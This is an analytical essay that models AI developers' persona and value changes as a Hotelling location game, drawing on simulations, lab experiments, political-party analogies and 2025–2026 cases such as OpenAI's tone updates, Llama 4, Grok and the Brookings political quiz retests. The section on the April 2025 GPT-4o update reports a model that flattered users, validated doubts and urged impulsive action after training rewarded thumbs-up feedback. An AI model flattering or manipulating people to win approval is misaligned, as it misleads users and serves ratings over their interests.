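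Raising the rate of random choices to one in a hundred increases the 99% distance for three players from 2 steps to 336, mostly because of how the distance is measured. About 3% of rounds now include a random move, and the measure excludes only the worst 1% of rounds, so some of those with random moves affect it. The players are probably still near the centre in nearly all the other rounds.

A more serious problem is that AI companies don't have 100 million rounds. If three developers start on the same side of the centre, they move inwards by about one step per round. On a scale of 3,001 positions, reaching the centre could take hundreds of rounds, which would be decades or centuries for a company that revises its model's persona four times a year. On a coarser scale, they would get there sooner. A pattern of wide swings could also last a long time, because three players make a random move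 only about once in 333 rounds.

### An equilibrium that nobody reaches

In these simulations, four or more players move around more than three do, even though, unlike three, they have pure equilibria when users are evenly spread. They split into two groups, one on each side of the centre, and both groups drift outwards a step at a time. Players are indifferent between the groups and choose between them at random, so sooner or later they all choose the same side. They then all move back to the centre, and the process starts again. The chance of all choosing the same side is 1/8 per round with four players but only 1/128 with eight, so players stray farther when there are more of them, as the table shows.

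The players don't come close to the equilibrium for four players, which has one pair at 1/4 and another at 3/4. Even if they reached those positions, they wouldn't stay, because each player does just as well anywhere between the pairs and may move there. Hanaki and colleagues prove that, on a fine enough scale, none of the pure equilibria for four or more players persists in the long run under this sort of play as mistakes become rarer.

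This weakens both sides of the argument about whether developers settle. Short-sighted sellers may not find a pure equilibrium even when one exists, and they won't necessarily range widely over the line when there is none. Here, sellers move least in the market with no pure equilibrium.

The tight clustering of larger groups also depends on a finely divided axis. With only 101 positions, the outward drift stops about 25 steps from the centre, a quarter of the axis's length. Eight players would usually get that far before they all chose the same side. Users would then see the market split into two personas, merge into one, and split again.

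### What people do in the laboratory

The simulated sellers are short-sighted by design. Dix and Auerbach provide some evidence in *Myopia in dynamic spatial games* that people are too. In 2017 they recruited 90 players, in 18 groups of five, for a game on a 21-by-21 grid. Players took turns in random order, and each could move one square or stay. They earned money according to the average area closest to them over the whole session, so thinking ahead could earn them more. Each player had a calculator that showed the effect of any arrangement, and the experimenters used it to see which moves players were considering. Sessions averaged 121 turns and 68 minutes of play.

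In most of the 2,178 decisions, players chose the move that paid best at that moment. Only 307 decisions, or 14%, looked like attempts to think further ahead, and players who made more of these earned no more than the others. Players who chose the best immediate move more often earned more. This slightly weakens the argument that a patient developer can stop the chase by anticipating its rivals, although anticipating four opponents on a grid is harder than anticipating two on a line. The grid also ruled out the move that drives the three-seller chase, because players couldn't jump over a rival and land right beside it in a single turn.

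Collins and Sherstyuk (1999), in *Spatial Competition with Three Firms*, tested the three-seller game itself. They compared people's choices with Shaked's equilibrium and found that the two broadly agreed, except that the choices were significantly more spread out than the theory predicts. Dix and Auerbach describe the players as randomising while avoiding both the centre and the edges. The players were not bunched at 0.5, then, as the simulated sellers were. (Hanaki and colleagues cite this experiment and a four-player one together as evidence of too many choices near the centre, which fits the four-player one better.)

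Collins and Sherstyuk consider three reasons for the extra spread: inexperience, choices that were only roughly optimal, and dislike of risk. Roughly optimal choices are a plausible reason because small errors lose little market share. If both rivals follow Shaked's equilibrium, a seller at 0.2, outside the middle half, still averages 30.8% of the market instead of 33.3%. Dislike of risk would explain why people avoided the centre, where a seller gets either a large share or a very small one. But the average share at the centre rises as rivals avoid it. If both rivals chose at random between 1/4 and 3/4, a seller at 1/2 would average 43.8%, so players would have to dislike risk quite strongly to stay away.

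With four sellers there is a pure equilibrium, with two sellers at 1/4 and two at 3/4, but whether people find it seems to depend on timing. *The East End, the West End, and King's Cross* (Huck, Müller and Vriend, 2002) reports an experiment in which groups of four played on an evenly populated line. Their choices formed three clusters, one near each equilibrium location and one at the centre. Experience didn't help them settle into the equilibrium, because the centre became more prominent over time.

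Huck, Müller and Vriend explain these clusters by players' best replies to one another. A seller that moves from 1/4 to 1/2 keeps its 25% share but gives the sellers at 3/4 a reason to move. A move that lost the mover nothing had a similar effect in the five-developer equilibrium.

Kephart and Friedman (2015), in *Hotelling revisits the lab*, repeated the four-seller game in two forms. Players again failed to reach the equilibrium when they all chose at the same time in each round, but they clearly converged towards it when they could move at any moment. This may be partly because players who choose simultaneously can all jump into the same gap, whereas a player who sees a rival take the gap can stay put.

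Simulated sellers who moved one at a time did not converge like this, so the order of moves can't be the whole explanation. People may also have stayed put when moving gained them nothing. Hanaki and colleagues simulated each of these conditions separately, but not both together, and neither alone brought the players to the equilibrium.

AI developers are closer to the continuous version, since they release models at different times and anyone can try a rival's model on the day it appears. That version provides the best laboratory evidence that competitors who watch one another can settle. However, the evidence comes from four sellers with customers spread evenly along the line, a case that has a pure equilibrium. Three sellers have no pure equilibrium, so being free to respond at any moment could just as well make them move more often. None of these experiments shows three sellers moving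 less as they gain experience.

### Talking it over

The earlier scheme, in which patient developers punish anyone who moves, works only if each developer understands the others' plans. Brown-Kruse, Cronshaw and Schenk tested a simpler version with two sellers in 1993. According to the Experimental Economics Center's *Experiments on Product Differentiation* (2006), the game had a one-in-eight chance of ending at random after each round, so it lasted eight rounds on average. Customers bought less from a seller that was farther away, so the two sellers together earned most at 1/4 and 3/4. Either could win sales from the other by moving inwards, but the game was likely enough to continue that the other could deter this by threatening to return to the centre.

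Without communication, the players overwhelmingly chose the centre. When they could chat by computer, they mostly chose 1/4 and 3/4, although their agreements weren't binding. Both outcomes are steady, but the second needs cooperation.

Dix and Auerbach report that Kruse and Schenk later tried uneven customer distributions. Players had trouble finding the most profitable arrangement even when they could communicate. They found it more often when the experimenters reduced the choice to two locations, the centre or one edge. A persona axis has many positions and probably an uneven spread of users, so three developers would find it even harder to cooperate without communicating. If they discussed their positions openly, they might break competition law.

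### Do political parties leapfrog?

Political parties have competed in this way for much longer than AI developers, and Osborne and Pitchik use their two equilibria to predict the platforms candidates will choose. Over many three-candidate races, either the platforms from all the races will be spread evenly across the middle half of the political spectrum, or one candidate will always be in the centre and the other two will usually be near the quarter points.

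The prediction is about separate races, but a version of it could also be tested on parties that compete in repeated elections. If three parties drew new positions for each election as in Shaked's equilibrium, all six left-to-right orders would be equally likely, so the parties would keep the same order from one election to the next one time in six. If one party stayed in the centre and the others drew as in the second equilibrium, they would keep the same order three times in 16. In either case, the order would change from one election to the next more than four times in five.

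Real parties change order much less than that. The political scientist Ian Budge and colleagues coded party manifestos from many democracies since 1945 and found that parties shift left or right between elections but mostly stay in their own part of the spectrum. They seldom overtake a neighbour, so they don't chase one another as sellers with no loyalties would. One well-known exception is Britain in 1997, when Labour's manifesto put it to the right of the Liberal Democrats.

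Another political scientist, Michael Laver, showed in *Policy and the Dynamics of Political Competition* (2005) how much this can depend on what parties are trying to do. He simulated parties that follow simple rules on a two-dimensional map of policy. A "Sticker" never moves. An "Aggregator" moves to the average position of its current supporters. A "Hunter" repeats its last move if that won votes, and otherwise turns round and tries a new direction. A "Predator" moves toward the largest party.

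Parties that are all Aggregators eventually stop moving. On the line used here, three of them starting at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would drift to 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, the arrangement that suits users best, and stay there. An outer party could gain by moving next to the middle one, but it doesn't look for that move because it considers only its current supporters.

Parties that follow the Hunter rule never settle, because it makes them move in every round. In Laver's simulations, they were good at winning votes and tended to circle at some distance from the centre of opinion. Each party's position kept changing, but the general pattern was fairly steady.

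An AI developer might behave like an Aggregator or a Hunter. One that trains its model on ratings from its existing users is close to an Aggregator. One that tries out a persona and keeps going in the same direction while its user numbers rise is a Hunter. Political parties may be a poor guide to which is more common, because a party's members and activists chose it for its position and resist changes to it, while a company can change its model's manner without anyone's permission.

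## How developers have changed personas and values since 2025

AI companies have often changed their models' personas. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default tone at least ten times between April 2025 and June 2026. But a developer can have many reasons for changing its model, and only some involve rivals.

If developers are chasing one another, then when one changes its model's persona or values, another should soon make a change on the same axis, and a developer with rivals close on both sides should eventually jump past one of them. If they are settling, the changes should get smaller or rarer. If the location game doesn't describe their behavior, the changes should follow something other than rivals' moves, such as complaints from a developer's own users, a new law, or its leaders' beliefs.

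A company's stated reasons for a change are weak evidence of whether it copied a rival, because it can always say its users asked for the change. Timing can also mislead, because a change may follow a rival's launch by chance. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, tracked 15 major launches by six AI services between May 2023 and December 2025. OpenAI's rivals made 11 of them, or about one every 89 days. If those launches fell at random, about 29% of changes to ChatGPT would come within 30 days after one of them, even if OpenAI ignored its rivals (1 − e^(−30/89) ≈ 0.29).

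### Three days of flattery

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and it edited the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

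The problem came from an attempt to give users what they liked. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures, including correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the model towards the answers that score well. This update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main score, which had been limiting flattery. In a trial before the launch, a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it based on the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

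Up to the launch, OpenAI behaved much like a seller in the location game, estimating where users wanted the model to be and moving there. But the game gives each user a single favourite point, and a person's reaction to one answer was a poor guide to what they wanted from the model over time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI then gave up a position that had done well in its own trial.

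Neither account mentions a rival or gives a figure for users gained or lost. A rival would hardly have had time to respond before the old version was back. OpenAI also promised users a choice of personalities, which became the menu described earlier.

In June 2025 OpenAI also withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. The withdrawn version was meant to improve answer length, but automated monitoring detected more problem content, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Both episodes suggest that undoing a change takes days, close to the fast case in the earlier payback test.

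### Warmer, cooler, warmer

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and users complained about losing the warmer GPT-4o. Six days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said an update would make GPT-5 warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", according to LatestLY's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5 Update With New Modes* (2025). OpenAI also brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

Altman was describing a persona between those of two OpenAI models. GPT-5 had to compete with GPT-4o on warmth, and the location game doesn't include a seller whose new shop competes with its old one.

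The complaints didn't visibly shrink ChatGPT's audience. Cohen and colleagues found that its daily mobile users grew by 5.0% from the 30 days before the launch to the 30 days after. Growth around the launch of o1-preview in September 2024 was 26.3%. The complaints may explain part of the difference, but ChatGPT was also much bigger by the later launch, and rapid growth is harder for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

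OpenAI kept adjusting its models' personas, and when it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it said users had told it that a model should be enjoyable to talk to as well as smart (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.1*, 2025). The next table lists that launch, the changes of tone in the release notes, and an update reported on June 25 (Gangwar, *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*, 2026).

| Date | Change in tone | Reason or benefit OpenAI gave | Days since last change |
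|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 12, 2025 | Warmer | Users want a model they enjoy talking to | |
| Jan 22, 2026 | More conversational | Smoother, more natural exchanges | 71 |
| Feb 10 | More measured and grounded | A better fit with the conversation | 19 |
| Mar 3 | Fewer caveats and dead ends | User feedback | 21 |
| Mar 16 | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" | Better tone in follow-ups | 13 |
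| May 28 | More natural, with fewer long or bullet-heavy answers | Easier to read | 73 |
| June 25 | "More fun to talk to" | Better conversation | 28 |

None of the reasons given for the changes involves a rival. The gaps between changes average a little over five weeks and aren't getting steadily longer, but the changes may be getting smaller. In 2025 OpenAI was correcting one model that flattered people and another that many found cold, and by March 2026 it was removing a few irritating phrases. Smaller changes would fit the view that developers settle on a persona, but the release notes describe the changes only in words, so judging their size is partly guesswork.

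ChatGPT's tone also went back and forth. It became more agreeable in April 2025, less so a few days later, and cooler with GPT-5. It then became warmer in November and January 2026, and more measured in February. These three reversals in under ten months look a little like the leapfrogging in the three-developer chase.

But a developer could reverse direction often even if it had no rivals. Suppose OpenAI aims for the same tone with every update and misses by a random amount each time. In any three consecutive updates, the second is equally likely to be the coolest, the middle one or the warmest. If it's the coolest or the warmest, the tone moves one way and then back, so the direction changes two times in three.

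For this to be a chase, rivals would need to move on the same axis between ChatGPT's moves. Each developer moves four times in the twelve-move cycle described earlier. At ChatGPT's pace, four moves take about five months, so the period since April 2025 is long enough to contain several full cycles. OpenAI's notes cover only its own models, so researchers looking for these cycles would need to score the warmth of several companies' models every few weeks.

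It matters little to users whether developers keep changing personas because they are chasing each other or because they keep narrowly missing the persona they want. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time in February 2026. In March it removed GPT-5.1, so people who loved that model's manner had only 119 days to use it there. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that in October 2026 OpenAI was still trying to reduce ChatGPT's flattery and make it contradict users when they were wrong.

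### Meta measures itself against Grok

The clearest case of a developer measuring its position against a rival's is Meta's. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta compared the model's political lean with Grok's. interest.co.nz lists Meta's figures:

- The model refused to respond on debated topics less than 2% of the time, down from 7% for its predecessor, Llama 3.3.
- Fewer than 1% of responses showed unequal refusals.
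- Its answers had a strong political lean about as often as Grok's did, and half as often as Llama 3.3's.

Gizmodo's *Meta Says Its Latest AI Model Is Less Woke* noted that Meta wanted a model that could present both sides of a contentious issue. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) described Meta and Grok as answering questions that other models refuse. Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, couldn't see why Meta would advertise fewer refusals, since refusals help make a model usable for many people.

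Meta said it was correcting a bias shared by all the leading models, which "historically have leaned left", as quoted in 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right*. On its own, the change could look like Meta starting to follow a rival with a distinctive position, but OpenAI had moved in a similar direction a little earlier. In early 2025 it rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to embrace "intellectual freedom" and oppose arbitrary restrictions on what people can explore with AI, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

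US politics had also changed. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg apologised for "too much censorship" on Meta's platforms, and an executive order later that year limited the government to buying language models it considered ideologically neutral. The order came too late to explain Llama 4, but the political pressure behind it had started earlier. If several developers respond to the same pressure, they will change at about the same time and in the same direction, as they would if they were chasing one another.

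Grok was the next model to change. In July 2025 a user asked it to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologised for "this idiotic response" and promised to fix it by the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates instead. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes the episode and cites a *New York Times* comparison in which Grok's July version gave more right-wing answers than its May version to over half of the questions, especially those on government and the economy.

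Musk's opinion as owner explains the correction better than the loss of users to Llama does, because he was objecting to one answer and the correction came overnight. The order of events would also fit one developer moving in response to another, since Meta had made Llama more like Grok three months before.

### The same political test, twice

Brookings, a research institute in Washington, also checked whether other chatbots had moved. The researcher David Rozado had given political quizzes to a range of language models in 2024, and Brookings repeated the exercise in 2025 with the same prompts and seven chatbots. This is a rare case of outsiders measuring the same developers' models more than once.

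One quiz, the Political Compass Test, has 62 questions and scores social and economic views separately. The other, from the Pew Research Center, has 16 questions and places people on a single scale from left to right. Brookings asked every question in a new chat, three times, and used the most common answer. If a chatbot declined to pick an option, Brookings told it to choose one, up to five times.

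| Chatbot | What Brookings found |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Llama | Still left of centre |
| Claude | Sonnet 4 usually answered, with added context; Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often |
| Gemini | Refused throughout |
| Grok | Moved right on the Political Compass, but came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz |
| Arya (from the social network Gab) | Furthest right on both quizzes |
| Truth Search (from Truth Social) | Left of centre on both quizzes |

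Brookings found no evidence that the mainstream chatbots other than Grok had become more conservative. This counts against the idea that developers chase each other's positions, because at least one rival should follow a developer that gains users by moving right. It also counts against the idea that politics in Washington was moving every developer.

The result for Llama is awkward for Meta, which had reported half as much political lean, but the two tests were different. Meta measured how often the model took a strong political stance on debated topics, while Brookings made it choose among fixed answers. A model can become more even-handed in conversation and still pick the left-leaning option when it has to choose.

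Grok's two results are just as hard to place on one line. Grok moved to the right on one quiz but stayed on the left in the other, perhaps because training that changes some of a model's answers doesn't change others. A developer that aims for 0.7 on the line may get a model that is at 0.7 on taxes and 0.3 on immigration.

The developers seem to have moved apart on refusals, although the evidence comes from two different measures. Meta reduced refusals to discuss a subject. Brookings counted refusals to take a side, and found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, often refused to state a political opinion even after several reminders. Sometimes it picked an option and said that the choice was arbitrary. Claude could discuss abortion at length and still decline to say whether it agreed with a statement about it.

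Two rounds of testing can't rule out cycles, because a model that moved right in the spring and back by the autumn would look as if it had never moved. Brookings also tested single questions in fresh chats, so the results are weak evidence of how a model behaves over a long conversation. Brookings knew of no industry-wide benchmark for political bias. OpenAI and Anthropic each have their own test, but Brookings complains that outsiders can't tell how the companies built them.

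### Why models resemble one another

The mainstream chatbots were on the same side of the political spectrum in both rounds of tests. Brookings attributes this to developers training their models on much of the same text. A large part of that text comes from Reddit, where users lean left, and from Wikipedia, which conservatives often accuse of leaning left. Competition might also explain the similarity, since sellers in the location game bunch together too, but shared training text is a simpler explanation.

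Truth Search, the chatbot on the conservative social network Truth Social, shows how much the underlying model matters. It runs on Perplexity, an AI search engine that draws on a wide range of websites. Truth Social had changed little except the sources. The chatbot cites a handful of conservative outlets in reply to every question, but its answers still came out left of centre on both quizzes.

Arya did reach the far right, but its answers were unreliable. When Brookings asked it each question three times, its answers varied for 42.5% of the questions. It also scrambled the options, turning "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly". If moving a long way from the usual training data makes a model worse, developers have a reason to stay near one another that doesn't depend on where users are. Moving would also be riskier, since users might leave because of the errors even if they liked the new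 values.

The place where the models have gathered is odd as well, if competition put them there. Developers that compete for share should crowd around the middle of their users' tastes. Unless chatbot users are well to the left of the American public, there should be users to win by moving right. (They may be, since much of ChatGPT's audience lives outside the United States, and the centre of an American quiz means little to them.)

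Shared data would make models similar from the start, while competition should make them more similar over time as developers learn what users want. The models in the political tests were alike in 2024 and mostly stayed where they were, which fits the shared-data explanation better. The pattern might differ for warmth or flattery, because developers adjust those far more often than a model's politics.

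Governments can also influence how models behave. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports on tests of whether models will engage in political criticism. The board suggests that some refusals may reflect particular governments' efforts to stifle such criticism, and that these refusals can spread to every product that uses the model. Such a restriction would make a model more cautious even if no user wanted it.

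### Rulebooks that look alike

Developers also publish the values they want their models to have, and OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since the version on intellectual freedom. The release notes list three updates in late 2025. The September update was mainly about agents, personalities and suggestions from the public. The October update covered delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the model, and the December update added rules for users aged 13 to 17. These changes mostly made the models more careful, and the reasons for them were safety and public feedback.

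OpenAI made a much larger revision on October 29, 2026, reorganising the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its stated reason, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, was that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

Readers disagreed about whether this update brought OpenAI closer to Anthropic. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) said it echoed Anthropic's constitution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thought the new version was much like the old one and, if anything, contrasted more with Claude's constitution. The Spec still consists mainly of rules for action, while the constitution emphasises character and virtue. Mowshowitz also regretted that OpenAI had removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be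 curious.

Both readings can be right, because one concerns the documents' format and the other their content. Two companies can each publish a document built around values and still want quite different behaviour from their models. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Three companies with rulebooks are more alike in how they explain themselves, but that doesn't put their models at the same point on any axis.

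The style changes are the part of the revision that matters most for the location game. OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules so that the model could adapt to each person's preferences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It kept a stronger default of approaching questions objectively. Users can ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it guesses that they would like it. OpenAI is therefore moving away from a single position on tone but holding one on objectivity, whereas a seller on Hotelling's street would move towards the customers.

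OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the new Spec. Counting a revised spec as a move in the Hotelling model therefore requires checking the AI model's behaviour too, since it can change months before or after the text does.

### Where the users went

If persona decided which chatbot people use, persona changes should affect market shares. The main change in shares so far is a slow decline in ChatGPT's lead. Cohen and colleagues found that ChatGPT's share of daily users across seven mobile apps fell from 89% to about 79% over the period to December 2025. Its daily users rose from 122 million to 392 million, but the market grew faster. With an unchanged share, ChatGPT would have had about 50 million more daily users.

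In the location game, one developer's gain is always another's loss, but Cohen and colleagues found that the whole market grew around each of the 15 launches they tracked, by 13.7% on average. Rivals often grew too, as ChatGPT did when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cohen and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, and the market was growing so fast that almost any two months would show an increase. Growth doesn't remove the incentive to move, since the same share of a bigger market is worth more. But a company whose user numbers have tripled may not feel the need to respond to every rival.

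The launches that moved shares mostly improved what the models could do. Gemini gained nearly three percentage points over three launches, and downloads rose by 373% with one of them, the image generator Nano Banana. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doubled Claude's daily users, was a stronger model. Persona changes usually come with performance improvements. OpenAI described GPT-5.1's main model as warmer, more intelligent and better at following instructions, so a rise in users after that launch would not show whether the warmth attracted them.

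Grok's market share gives a rough idea of how little political position matters to most people. If everyone picked the chatbot closest to their own politics, Grok should have won much of the market after it moved right, since the other big chatbots were on the left or declined to answer. In December 2025, Grok, Copilot, DeepSeek and Perplexity together had about 9% of daily mobile users. Grok's mixed quiz results may have blurred its position, and many people use a chatbot because it came with their phone or was the first they heard of. Still, Grok's share is far below what it would be if people chose by politics alone, which may explain why OpenAI and Google didn't move right too.

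Market share isn't the main goal of all these companies. Claude had only about 0.5% of daily mobile users in December 2025, but each brought in about $28 a year, compared with $9 for a ChatGPT user and 60 cents for a Gemini user. Claude's mobile app earned more than Gemini's with roughly a twenty-fifth of the users. If Anthropic changed Claude's manner to please a wider public, it would need more than 40 new users at Gemini's revenue per user to make up for each regular paying user who left. Google can put the number of users ahead of revenue per user because Gemini protects its search advertising.

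Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, over limits on how its models may be used, might have been a better test of whether values attract users. Cohen and colleagues think that Anthropic's willingness to give up some business strengthens its brand among professionals, but they call the effect on particular groups of users uncertain, and their data end before 2026. Later figures show strong growth. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reported in September that the share of new users who remained after six months had risen from 25% to 45%. Hardly any of the visits came from advertising. Visit counts can't show whether people came because they admired Anthropic's stance, because they had seen it in the news or because Claude had become better at their work.

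Even estimates of ChatGPT's market share differ widely. In June 2026, Hale reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) that its share had dropped below half, partly because people were choosing Gemini. For September, EconoTimes reported in *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) that ChatGPT had more than 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots. ChatGPT can't have won back a third of the market over the summer, so these estimates almost certainly measure different things. A study of how a persona change affects market share would have to use one measure throughout, and could detect only an effect larger than that measure's error.

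OpenAI's update of January 22, 2026 may offer the cleanest test of whether tone wins users. OpenAI made ChatGPT more conversational by editing the system prompt, without a new model, and made it more measured 19 days later. If tone wins users, the trends in daily use of ChatGPT and its rivals should change slightly at each date, in opposite directions. OpenAI has the figures for ChatGPT, and app-tracking firms sell estimates for its rivals.
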